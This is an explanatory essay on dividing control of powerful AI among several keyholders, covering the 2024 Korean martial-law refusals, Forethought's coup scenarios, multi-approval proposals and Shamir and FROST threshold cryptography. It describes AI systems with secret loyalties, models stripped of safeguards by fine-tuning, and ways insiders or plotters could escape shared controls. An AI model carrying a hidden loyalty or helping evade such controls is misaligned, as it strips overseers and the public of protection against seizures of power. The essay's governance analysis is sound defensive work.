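# Requiring several keyholders to command an AI system: cryptographic power-sharing and its limits

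## Why divide control of an AI system among several people

Under proposals for cryptographic power-sharing, a powerful AI system would run, or carry out certain orders, only after several people or governments had approved. Cryptography or specialised hardware would enforce the rule, so ordering an operator to bypass it would not be enough. The idea borrows from some banks, which split the keys to large accounts among several officers, and from militaries, which require two people to carry out an order to use a nuclear weapon. The newer motive is political. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, but AI may remove the need for them.

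### Refusal as a check on rulers

South Korea's martial law crisis of December 2024 is a well-documented case of how refusal works. At 22:27 on 3 December, Yoon Suk-yeol, then the country's president, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional power to demand that he lift it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how several officers resisted. The helicopters carrying the troops needed clearance from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross the capital's airspace. Kim refused at 22:46 and twice more, because nobody would give a clear purpose for the flight. The helicopters landed at 23:40, some 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, under orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, told his troops not to cross the bridge to it. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, a legal officer in the Army's 1st Corps, reported that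 the corps's orders were illegal, and the corps sent no one. *The Martial Law Crisis* (The Diplomat, 2025) reports that the commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade kept his men's live ammunition in his own possession. At 01:02 the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

The late helicopters cannot be the whole explanation, since they still landed more than eighty minutes before the vote. Soldiers had time to clear the chamber but did not. In its April 2025 ruling removing Yoon from office, the Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to public resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025).

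Many people did obey. Other army corps sent troops, some soldiers broke windows to get into the Assembly, and police sealed the grounds, so members had to climb the walls. Won recounts that seven legal officers of the Defense Counterintelligence Command objected to a search of the election commission's servers, but troops entered the commission anyway. The Constitutional Court later removed the national police chief for carrying out Yoon's orders, Newsday reported, although Won counts him among those who resisted because he arrested no lawmakers.

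Witnesses still dispute who gave which orders. The former head of the Army Special Warfare Command testified that Yoon phoned and ordered him to drag people out of the building, but the former defence minister denied it (The Korea Times, 2025). Another commander withdrew similar testimony in December 2025 (Lokmat Times, *Ex-military commander recants testimony on Yoon's alleged order to arrest lawmakers*, 2025), after the court had found that Yoon gave the order.

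The ruling is important for shared control of AI because South Korea already required several approvals for martial law: the cabinet had to deliberate before a declaration, and the prime minister and relevant ministers had to countersign it. The court found that they did not countersign, and Yoon went ahead. The legal requirement failed within minutes, and the only check came from people further down the chain of command.

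### How AI could remove the check

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could free rulers from depending on human cooperation. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a wider workforce, which spreads power among more people. AI systems that outperform human experts and can control robots could do the same work. A ruler has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could train an AI workforce to obey one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, and a successful coup leader could later replace even close allies. The army would not have to be fully automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

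Such a system can come into service without anyone planning a coup. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, pushes for the robots to obey presidential orders. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but leave it unclear which takes priority when the two conflict. The paper also considers secret loyalties, where a system is trained to have a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

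Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar partly accept the objection that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal by default, and that legislators, lawyers and the armed forces will closely scrutinise anything that carries weapons. They answer that scrutiny weakens in a crisis, and that a head of state has a legitimate claim to obedience which is hard to tell apart, in advance, from an illegitimate one. Their argument assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed when they wrote, in April 2025, and governments that deploy it in place of people. Some deployment has begun. A later Forethought article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, cites reports that Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, was used in the US raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and to help with targeting in the fighting with Iran. Using AI to help with targeting does not replace the soldiers,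 however, so one of them could still refuse.

The Korean case supports the premise that refusal matters. Kim, Cho and Ryu also each made up their own minds, so a mistake by one of them did not settle what the others would do. Automation could take away that independence even if developers meant well, because copies of an AI model don't have it. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers learned in training. A thousand copies with the same weights will tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so whoever shapes that response does so for the whole force.

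One way to restore the possibility of refusal is to train government AI systems to follow the law and not merely instructions. Forethought proposes this "law-following AI" but acknowledges open questions, such as which laws the systems should follow and how they should judge whether an act would break one. Commanders may not want weapons that make that judgment. A leader with good AI advice might also draft justifications that the systems would wrongly accept.

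### Approvals that a machine can count

The other remedy relies less on the AI system's judgment. Designers would build the system, or the equipment around it, so that an important order has no effect until several people have approved it. Forethought lists this kind of multi-party authorization as one possible rule for autonomous weapons, along with a cap on how much autonomous force any one human can command. A countersignature would then be a technical requirement for the order to take effect, which it was not in Seoul.

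A keyholder is a person or body whose approval counts towards authorizing an action. A k-of-n rule, or threshold, allows any k of n keyholders, but no fewer, to authorize an action. Under a 3-of-5 rule, for example, any three of the five keyholders are enough.

Keyholders approve an order by signing it digitally. Each has a private key, which is a long secret number, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. The keyholder's device uses the private key and the exact text of the order to compute the signature, a string of digits. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the text, without learning the private key. If someone changes one character of the order afterwards, the check fails.

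Suppose five officials hold keys to a military AI system under a 3-of-5 rule. A commander drafts an order and sends it to all five, and those who agree sign it. A program or chip between the commander and the AI system checks each signature against a stored list of the five public keys. It passes the order on only if it finds valid signatures from at least three different keyholders.

This is a narrower check than the one in Seoul. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed that text. It is not evidence that the signer understood the order, had been told the truth about it, or signed willingly. The program counts signatures and does not check whether the order is lawful. Colonel Kim asked what the flight was for and did not like the answer; under a threshold rule, a keyholder would have to ask that question. There would also be few keyholders, perhaps five in place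 of thousands of soldiers and officials, and they would act at a single moment, whereas soldiers can go slow, or turn up and do nothing, long after the order has gone out.

Anyone with a copy of the model's weights and enough computers can run the model without the program that counts the keyholders' signatures. A rule enforced only by the surrounding software therefore binds only people who can neither access the weights nor change the software.

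### Three meanings of human control

Public statements about keeping AI under human control tend to run together arrangements that give people quite different powers.

The best-known safeguard is the human in the loop, where the system waits for a person to approve an action before taking it. One person's approval can be enough, whether that person is a junior officer or the ruler.

When an action requires approval from several people, no single person can start it, but a single person can't necessarily prevent it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three keyholders can go ahead even if the other two object. A group large enough to prevent authorization is called a blocking group. If k of n keyholders must approve, the smallest blocking group has n − k + 1 members, which is three in this example.

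Letting each of several people stop the system requires a different design. One option is to require unanimity (k = n), so that every keyholder can veto an action before it starts. But that veto cannot stop a weeks-long campaign that has already begun. For that, each keyholder needs a separate power to halt the system while it is running, and the system must actually halt when someone uses that power. With either approach, one stubborn keyholder could paralyse the system, and in some designs so could a thief with one stolen key.

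Events in November 2026 show how far apart these meanings can be. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In China's account, published in Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026), Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control at all times. Neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

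Read literally, both formulas allow control by one person. "A human being" is singular, and "involved" may mean less than "approving". An American commander could satisfy Bessent's wording for American systems and a Chinese commander for Chinese ones, without either country gaining any say over the other's systems. An army of machines that took orders only from one president would satisfy it too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear such an army, yet it would be fully under human control. The understanding may still be worth having because it addresses the danger of machines starting a war by themselves, but neither statement covers who commands the machines.

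### Two purposes

People may want several keyholders for either of two reasons, and a design that serves one can be useless for the other.

A government may only want to stop an officer, engineer or intruder from using the system without permission. Militaries do this with the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to be present and agree before a sensitive act. The rule still serves this purpose if the ruler chooses the keyholders, can dismiss them and owns all the equipment, because it isn't meant to constrain the ruler.

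Binding rulers to one another is much harder, because the person with the most power over the AI system may be the one the others need to restrain. Keyholders who owe their posts to that person add little. The court found that Yoon told his defence minister to deploy troops, and that the minister then had officers locate 14 people for possible arrest. A 2-of-2 rule with these two men as keyholders would not have stopped their orders. Also requiring the signature of the Assembly's speaker would have been a real obstacle, but the speaker was one of the 14, and making a keyholder's approval indispensable gives others a reason to arrest that person.

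Rulers may have reason to accept such limits on themselves. Forethought argues that even very powerful leaders would have good reason to want protection against a coup by one of their number if they did not know who would come out on top. Allies of a strongman have a more immediate reason. If AI can replace them once they have helped, holding a key the strongman needs may be their only remaining leverage. Requiring rulers to act together makes them safer from each other, but it may not make anyone outside the group safer from them.

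Getting approval from several people also takes time. Forethought concedes that safeguards may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting a democracy is of little use if it loses to a foreign competitor. A system that makes thousands of decisions a minute cannot wait for three signatures on each, so somebody has to decide which orders need approval and how much each approval covers.

Many of the remaining questions are about engineering, such as whether designers can divide a key so that no keyholder ever has all of it, and whether they can make an AI system depend on that key so thoroughly that a stolen copy is useless without it. Nuclear command offers decades of experience with shared control, but it is unclear how much of that experience applies to software, which anyone with access can copy. Even a sound design leaves the keyholders vulnerable to deception, bribery and force, and leaves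 a great deal of power with whoever builds and updates the system. The political questions are whether a handful of rulers would keep an agreement to share control once one of them saw a way out of it, and whether anyone could ever remove them if they did keep it.

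## Proposals to require several approvals

Some published proposals apply the approval step to orders, others to research, the model weights or the chips that run a model. This choice determines who must consent and how often. A rule about orders might come up many times a day, while a rule about releasing weights might come up perhaps once in a model's life. Most of these proposals take up only a few sentences of a longer work, and several do not say how many keyholders there should be.

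### Orders to autonomous weapons

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups starts from the principle that no single person should control enough fully autonomous weapons to seize power. It sketches two ways to achieve this.

With divided command, the armed forces keep their existing hierarchy and each lower-ranking officer controls a small group of weapons. A general who wants a large force needs those officers to cooperate, as generals do now, and no program counts approvals. The number of people a plotter needs depends on how many weapons each officer controls. If 50 officers had 20 drones each, a plotter who needed 300 drones would have to win over 15 officers.

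Under joint approval, a large group of weapons acts as one coordinated force, but its orders take effect only after several high-ranking officials approve them. Larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought does not say how many approvals would be needed or what would check them.

If 15 officers join a plot under divided command, the plotter gets 300 drones, and the other 700 stay with officers who have not joined and may resist. Under joint approval with a 3-of-5 rule, three officials can take control of all 1,000. Divided command also keeps a person in charge of each group after an operation has begun, so an officer who has second thoughts can still stop, much as Colonel Cho held his troops back from the bridge in Seoul. But fifty officers cannot steer a thousand drones as a single swarm, and a military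 that buys autonomous weapons for their speed may not want to give up that speed.

If larger changes require more approvals, someone has to decide which changes are large, a problem Forethought does not discuss. A commander could split a major change of objective into small steps that each need only the lower number of approvals. A court's veto is useful only if the judges hear about an order in time to block it.

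In discussing who should interpret the rules that AI systems follow, Forethought warns that a committee could stage a coup if the systems deferred to it completely. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the government and the legislature, the military would probably ignore it, but AI systems trained to obey the court would not. The same objection applies to a group of keyholders.

Neither design helps if the AI in the weapons has a secret loyalty and ignores the rule. Forethought suggests guarding against this by buying weapons from several suppliers, so that no single supplier's machines would be enough for a coup. It also suggests using AI from several developers both to design the weapons and to pilot them, and recommends a hard-coded remote off-switch that would work whatever the AI has learned. These precautions would also apply to general-purpose robots that someone could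 quickly turn into a fighting force.

Forethought presents these as candidate rules and says it is very uncertain which would work best. American law is far from requiring any of them. According to Forethought's later article on government AI, only a Department of Defense directive governs autonomous weapons in the US, and the government could rescind it at any time. The article suggests using the defence and intelligence bills to set firmer rules, since Congress has to pass them every year.

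### AI research and models without safeguards

A plotter who can shape the AI inside weapons may not need anyone's approval to command those weapons. Forethought argues that once AI systems do most of the research at an AI company, an executive could tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. The executive could also have them produce a model that does not refuse harmful requests, and keep it for private use.

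A company cannot easily forbid such work, because some of it is legitimate. Researchers developing ways to detect secret loyalties, for example, may need to create models that have them. Forethought suggests two alternatives. The company could allow the work by default, log it, and later check whether it fell within the person's official duties. Or it could train its AI systems to refuse this kind of research until several people have explicitly approved it. Projects that use a lot of computing power could require more approvals and closer review, because they are more likely to produce a powerful model without safeguards or a secret loyalty that nobody else can detect.

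Computing power is a better guide to some of these dangers than to others. Training a new frontier model takes an enormous amount, but removing the safeguards from an existing model may take very little, since it needs only fine-tuning, a short period of further training. A May 2025 security report from Anthropic describes removing safeguards as probably easy for anyone who has the weights. Forethought acknowledges that technical staff fine-tune models all the time and that any of those runs could produce a model that breaks the rules. It calls for more research on the problem.

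Training an AI system to wait for sign-off is also weaker enforcement than a program that counts signatures, because the system will wait only as reliably as it follows the rest of its training. A model without safeguards may not wait at all, so the company has to control access to such models separately. Forethought suggests requiring permission from several people, allowing use only through an interface that records everything, or not training such models. It says the protection must hold against the most senior insiders, but does not specify who the keyholders should be.

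Other measures in the report would spread control without a formal threshold. Different teams would run different stages of development, and more than one person would review all the code. Staff would also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters them, and keep copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. Comparing fingerprints later would expose tampering, but not a secret loyalty that was already in the weights when staff took the first fingerprint.

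Forethought also proposes contracts that give an AI company and the government each a veto over especially dangerous projects or deployments. This amounts to a 2-of-2 rule enforced by law, with no special technology. Forethought considers contracts one of the more promising options because they are relatively easy to introduce and neither side can rewrite them alone. They would offer less protection against a government that had stopped obeying its courts.

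### Encrypted weights divided among nine countries

The most detailed plan for sharing control between governments is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Under the plan, a group of mostly democratic countries would jointly fund the development of AGI and hire one or more companies to build it.

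MacAskill's plan is named after Intelsat, an international organisation founded to establish and own the global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. Unlike Intelsat, which shared its technical information with its members, the plan would keep any single member from having usable weights.

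The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The US would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to train into the AI or when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

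Two technical measures would back up the voting rules. The project would encrypt the model weights, making them unreadable without a key, and distribute parts to each founding member. Two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to decrypt the weights. The project would also spread its data centres across the founding countries, with half of the capacity in the US, and fit them with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use.

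MacAskill proposes both devices because the US might take full control of the data centres and shut its partners out once the project has built AGI. The encryption is supposed to leave the US without a working model, and the switches to leave it without working computers. MacAskill does not say whether one country could use the switches on its own. Presumably it could, because a switch that needed American consent would be no use against the US. In that case, six governments would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, but any one of nine could shut down the computers. A government could then threaten a shutdown over an unrelated dispute, a risk MacAskill does not discuss.

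A member could escape both devices by training its own model elsewhere. The draft treaty attached to the plan therefore requires members to get the organisation's approval before any training run above a set size, initially 10^27 calculations. Members would also have to accept inspections to confirm that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits and access to its models if they respected the same limit. Countries that did not respect it would lose all AI-related trade with members.

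MacAskill argues that the US would have reason to agree to this because it would still control most decisions and would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips. The other countries could also apply pressure, for instance by refusing to sell the machines needed to make advanced chips. MacAskill accepts that many of these demands look unlikely today, but expects them to become more realistic if governments believe that AGI is close.

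MacAskill proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible". He describes the whole note as unfinished work on a line of research he does not plan to continue, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He also says that a drawback of any international project is that secrets are harder to keep when more countries are involved.

The draft treaty, which would set up only an interim organisation, specifies how much of the computing capacity goes on American territory but contains nothing about encrypted weights or kill switches. Without these, governments that signed it as drafted would have to trust each other to keep to the agreement. The draft also drops the requirement that two thirds of the founders separately consent to major decisions, which would then need only two thirds of the votes.

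Even the fuller version leaves basic engineering questions open. "Parts" could mean pieces of the encrypted weights or shares of the key that unlocks them. If a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, the host country might copy them at that point, unless the hardware keeps them hidden from its owner. If it did copy them, the six governments would have controlled only the first use.

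### Weekly permission for AI chips

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, instead looks for a way to slow AI development everywhere at once. If AI close to superintelligence began to risk catastrophic damage, he would want to be able to cut available worldwide computing power by 90–99% for a year or two to give people time to prepare. He would support this only if he became convinced that making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes was not enough.

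Under his proposal, manufacturers would put trusted hardware into industrial AI equipment. Trusted hardware is a chip, or a protected part of one, built to run only approved code and to store secrets that even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware would let the equipment keep running only if it received fresh signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Any one of the three could therefore stop the equipment by not signing. Consumer devices would be exempt.

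Each week's signatures would work on every chip covered by the scheme, so the three bodies would have no practical way to keep one laboratory or army running while everyone else's machines stopped. Buterin adds that the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. That would make it hard for the bodies to give signatures privately to a favoured user.

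He wants this all-or-nothing property because he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he observes that governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. A shutdown enforced only by law could accumulate exemptions until it no longer covered the most dangerous users. He similarly objects to export controls on chips because they depend on trusting one's own side. He also rejects Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the US should race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits, and would rather restrict everyone equally.

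Buterin also argues that developers would lose little as long as the signatures kept coming, and that inspectors could check equipment at random. He expects people to resist extending the scheme to ordinary laptops because having to go online every week would be annoying. Because the rule concerns hardware, he says, it would outlast changes in how companies train AI. He contrasts it with SB 1047, a proposed Californian law that relied on training costs, which soon became a poor guide to what a model could do.

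The same property makes the scheme a poor defence against a coup. The signatures cover every use of the chips, so a president with an army of obedient machines would receive the same weekly permission as a hospital. To stop the president, one of the three bodies would have to stop the hospital and every other large user in the world. It might do that to prevent a global catastrophe, but it seems unlikely to do so over a power struggle in one country. Even if it did, the machines could keep running for up to a week, until their current permission expired, whereas the events in Seoul were over in a few hours.

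Buterin describes the scheme as an imperfect stopgap. It does not cover laptops, and he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The scheme is meant to give people time to build defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation.

### Two-person access to weights at Anthropic

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, already requires a second person to approve an employee's access to model weights. According to its May 2025 report, the employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get the approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists the same control, which by then also applied to other sensitive resources.

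The rule originated outside AI. Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 measures describes it as already established at other security-conscious organisations, and the company had discussed it publicly in July 2023. In 2024 Aschenbrenner called for sign-off with several keys inside AI laboratories. The same year RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on protecting model weights, which Anthropic's security standard cites as guidance.

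Requiring a second person to approve requests makes it harder for a thief who takes over one employee's account to reach the weights. According to the February 2026 report, Anthropic designed this level of security to resist most criminals and corporate spies, but does not claim that it would stop "sophisticated insiders" or the most capable state attackers. It defines sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access, or can request temporary access, to the systems that process the weights. These are the same people whose requests the two-person rule governs. In 2025 the company was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls in general.

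The rule also does not determine what anyone does with a model once it is running. Anthropic supplies the US government with versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, that refuse fewer requests related to national security. They run on Amazon's classified cloud services, and in February 2026 Anthropic was not monitoring how people used them. Requiring two Anthropic employees to approve access to the weights would not give anyone outside the government a say in what officials ask the model to do.

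Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) comes closer to binding the people in charge. It recommends that once AI can greatly accelerate research in fields such as weapons or AI itself, every frontier developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could do little to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. But Anthropic said it could not promise to follow this industry-wide recommendation alone, and the recommendation does not specify approval by several people. The company's own plan was to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour. A revised version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July.

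Of the arrangements below, only the rule on employees' access to weights is in use.

| What needs approval | Keyholders | How many must agree | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a large autonomous force, under divided command (Forethought) | Officers who each control a few weapons | As many as control the weapons needed | Each group obeys only its own officer | On paper |
| Orders to a large autonomous force, under joint approval (Forethought) | High-ranking officials, perhaps with a court veto | Several; more for larger changes of objective | Not specified | On paper |
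| Sensitive AI research (Forethought) | Not specified | Several; more as computing power rises | AI systems refuse to help without sign-off | On paper |
| Access to models without safeguards (Forethought) | Not specified | More than one | Company access controls | On paper |
| Decrypting the weights in "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | Nine founding countries | Two thirds | Encryption, if feasible | On paper; absent from the draft treaty |
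| Shutting down the data centres in "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | Leaders of the same nine countries | Not specified; presumably one | Kill switches | On paper; absent from the draft treaty |
| Running industrial AI chips for another week (*d/acc*) | Three international bodies | All three | Trusted hardware in the equipment | On paper |
| Employee access to model weights (Anthropic) | The employee who asks and a second person | Both | Company access controls | In use at Anthropic as of February 2026 |

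## Splitting a key and choosing how many must agree

Several of these proposals require a group to control a key that no single member has. Secret sharing does this by giving each keyholder a number called a share. Any k shares are enough to work out the key, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. If each keyholder instead had a copy of the key, any one of them could act alone. If the key were cut into pieces, nobody could use it after one piece went missing, and a thief who collected most of the pieces would have only a few digits left to guess.

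### Shamir's method

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known version in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they need one lock for every possible group of five, with a key for each of the six scientists outside that group. That requires 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

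Shamir's solution needs one number per scientist. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. So a dealer can hide a secret as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and give each keyholder one other point on the line. Any two keyholders can draw the line and read off the secret. If the rule requires three keyholders, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1:

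f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Here s is the secret, and the dealer picks the other coefficients at random. Keyholder i receives the share f(i). Nobody receives f(0), which is the secret. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p larger than both s and n, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p.

For example, under a 2-of-3 rule with p = 17, a secret of 7 and a random slope of 5 give f(x) = 7 + 5x. At x = 1, 2 and 3, f(x) is 12, 17 and 22. The shares are the remainders after dividing by 17, so the three keyholders hold 12, 0 and 5.

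To recover the secret, k keyholders multiply each share by a weight and add the results:

s = sum of λᵢ × f(i), where λᵢ is the product of j ÷ (j − i) over every other participating keyholder j

Suppose the first and third keyholders meet. The first keyholder's weight is 3 ÷ (3 − 1), or 3 ÷ 2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1. The weight is therefore 3 × 9 = 27, which reduces to 10. The third keyholder's weight is 1 ÷ (1 − 3), or −1 ÷ 2, which becomes −9 and reduces to 8. The weighted sum of their shares is 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160, which leaves a remainder of 7.

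The first keyholder alone can't do this. A share of 12 means only that the secret plus the slope equals 12, modulo 17. A secret of 0 would fit a slope of 12, and a secret of 16 would fit a slope of 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. The same argument covers any k − 1 shares, but it requires modular arithmetic. With ordinary numbers and a positive slope, a keyholder with a share of 12 would know that the secret was below 12.

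Real systems use primes with dozens of digits, so the chance of guessing the key is negligible. The scheme's security doesn't otherwise depend on any computation being hard, because fewer shares than the threshold don't contain the information needed to recover the key.

Shamir's basic scheme does not detect false shares. If the third keyholder handed in 6 when the true share was 5, the calculation would give 15, with no sign that anything was wrong. Later schemes add published data that keyholders can use to check shares.

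### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir suggested using the scheme to sign company cheques. Each executive would carry a share on a magnetic card. A machine would accept any three cards, rebuild the company's signing key, sign the cheque and destroy the key.

For a moment, though, the machine has the whole key. Anyone who had tampered with the machine could copy the key and sign alone from then on without the executives noticing. If the key controlled an army, three officials who approved one harmless exercise could unknowingly give that person permanent command.

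A threshold signature removes that moment, because the keyholders produce the signature jointly and no device ever has the whole key. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, treat this as the defining feature of threshold cryptography. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets American cryptographic standards.

The first step is to create the key. A trusted dealer could create it and hand out shares, but the dealer would then know the key. The keyholders can instead generate it together. *Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as more secure but arguably more complex. Each keyholder picks a random polynomial, sends every other keyholder one value of it, and adds up the values received.

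Three keyholders could arrive at the earlier example if the first picks 2 + x, the second 4 + 3x and the third 1 + x. The first keyholder gets 3 from their own polynomial and receives 7 and 2 from the others, for a share of 12. The other two get shares of 0 and 5 in the same way. The three polynomials add up to 7 + 5x, so the group's key is 7, but nobody has calculated it, and each keyholder knows only one of the three numbers (2, 4 and 1) that add up to it.

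The keyholders also need a public key. Each one puts their part of the secret key through an operation that is easy to perform and, its designers hope, practically impossible to reverse. They usually multiply a fixed point on an elliptic curve by their part, which is a number. Adding the resulting points gives the group's public key. Each keyholder also publishes similar data about the rest of their polynomial, so the others can check the values they receive.

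Software for joint key generation exists. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) describes packages that let medical research sites create a joint decryption key, so that every site must help to decrypt a result. The packages are designed for sites that all follow the protocol, and a site that sends a malformed contribution can corrupt the result without triggering an error. Rival officials could not safely rely on each other to follow the protocol. Brandão and Peralta require anyone submitting a threshold scheme to NIST to prove that it protects the key even when some participants cheat.

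FROST is a widely studied scheme for the signing itself. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes two rounds of messages between the signers and a coordinator, who doesn't need to hold any secret.

In the first round, each signer picks secret random numbers for one-time use and sends the coordinator their public versions, made with the same one-way operation. In the second, the coordinator sends every signer the text of the order and the full list of public versions. Each signer uses these to compute a number called the challenge, which changes if anyone alters the text. The signer then produces a partial signature:

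partial signature = random number + weight × share × challenge

FROST uses two random numbers per signer to block a forgery that worked against some earlier schemes, but this example uses one each to keep the arithmetic short. The first and third keyholders sign with a challenge of 3, using their weights of 10 and 8. The first picks the random number 2 and computes 2 + 10 × 12 × 3 = 362, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. The third picks 9 and computes 9 + 8 × 5 × 3 = 129, which leaves 10. The coordinator adds 5 and 10 to get 15. One person with the whole key, 7, and a random number of 11 would have computed 11 + 7 × 3 = 32, which also leaves 15.

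To verify the signature, a program multiplies the fixed point by 15 and checks that the result equals three times the public key plus the public version of 11. It does this without access to 11 or 7. The random numbers stop the coordinator from working out a signer's share from a partial signature, but a signer who reuses a random number for two different orders could reveal their share.

The program receives the same kind of signature that a single signer would produce, so the signature doesn't show which keyholders approved. Designers who want a record of who approved can have the program count separate signatures instead, but then someone must update its list of public keys whenever a keyholder changes.

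FROST also needs every signer who joins a session to finish it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, one person who agrees to sign and then goes silent forces the coordinator to start again with somebody else. Connolly and colleagues suggest that participants who misbehave, including by refusing to take part, could reasonably be excluded from later sessions. That makes sense when the participants are servers and silence is a fault. But political keyholders are there to refuse when they should, so the coordinator should not be able to exclude them for refusing.

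The mathematics does not stop k willing keyholders from pooling their shares, rebuilding the key and giving it to one person. They need to conspire only once. Storing the shares in hardware that will not release them makes this harder, provided the keyholders cannot get around the hardware.

### When keyholders die, leave or multiply

If one of five keyholders dies under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of the remaining four can still sign, but it now takes only two to block a signature instead of three. The survivors can recreate the missing share for a successor, because any three shares determine the polynomial from which all the shares are drawn. With a suitable protocol, they can do this without revealing their own shares to one another. If the rule requires all five to agree, one death makes the key unusable. A group could guard against that by keeping a backup of the key, but whoever held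 the backup could sign without any of the keyholders.

A keyholder who leaves is harder to deal with, because nobody can prove that the departing keyholder has destroyed their share. Shamir suggested changing the polynomial while keeping the secret the same. In the 2-of-3 example, the keyholders could move from 7 + 5x to 7 + 3x, which gives them new shares of 10, 13 and 16. They can do this without a dealer. Each one picks a random polynomial that equals 0 at x = 0, sends the others their values, and adds the values they receive to their old share.

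A thief who stole the first keyholder's old share, 12, and later the second keyholder's new share, 13, would calculate the wrong secret, 11. Regular renewal therefore defeats someone who breaks into one device after another, an attack that Brandão and Peralta ask designers to consider. But two old shares still give 7, so colleagues who served together and kept their old shares could rebuild the key years after leaving.

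Shutting them out completely requires a new key. Someone then has to install the new public key on every machine that checks signatures, and a person who can do that could install any key. This is one form of update authority, the power to change the components the arrangement depends on.

Keyholders can also admit new members without changing existing shares. In the original example, a fourth keyholder would receive f(4) = 27, which leaves 10. Adding members changes the balance of power even though k stays the same. If a president adds two loyal keyholders to a 3-of-5 group, it becomes a 3-of-7 group. The president then needs only one of the original five to authorize an order, and blocking one takes five members instead of three.

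Some keyholders can be given more weight by giving them more shares. In Shamir's example, a company's president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, with a threshold of three shares. Three executives can sign a cheque together, as can a vice-president and one other executive, and the president can sign alone. That suits a company, but if the aim is to restrain the president, every keyholder should have fewer shares than the threshold.

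### Whether the mathematics will hold

Unlike secret sharing, digital signatures depend on a calculation being too hard to carry out, because the public key contains enough information to determine the private key. All five versions of FROST that Connolly and colleagues specify use elliptic curves, and in late 2026 AI systems found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography.

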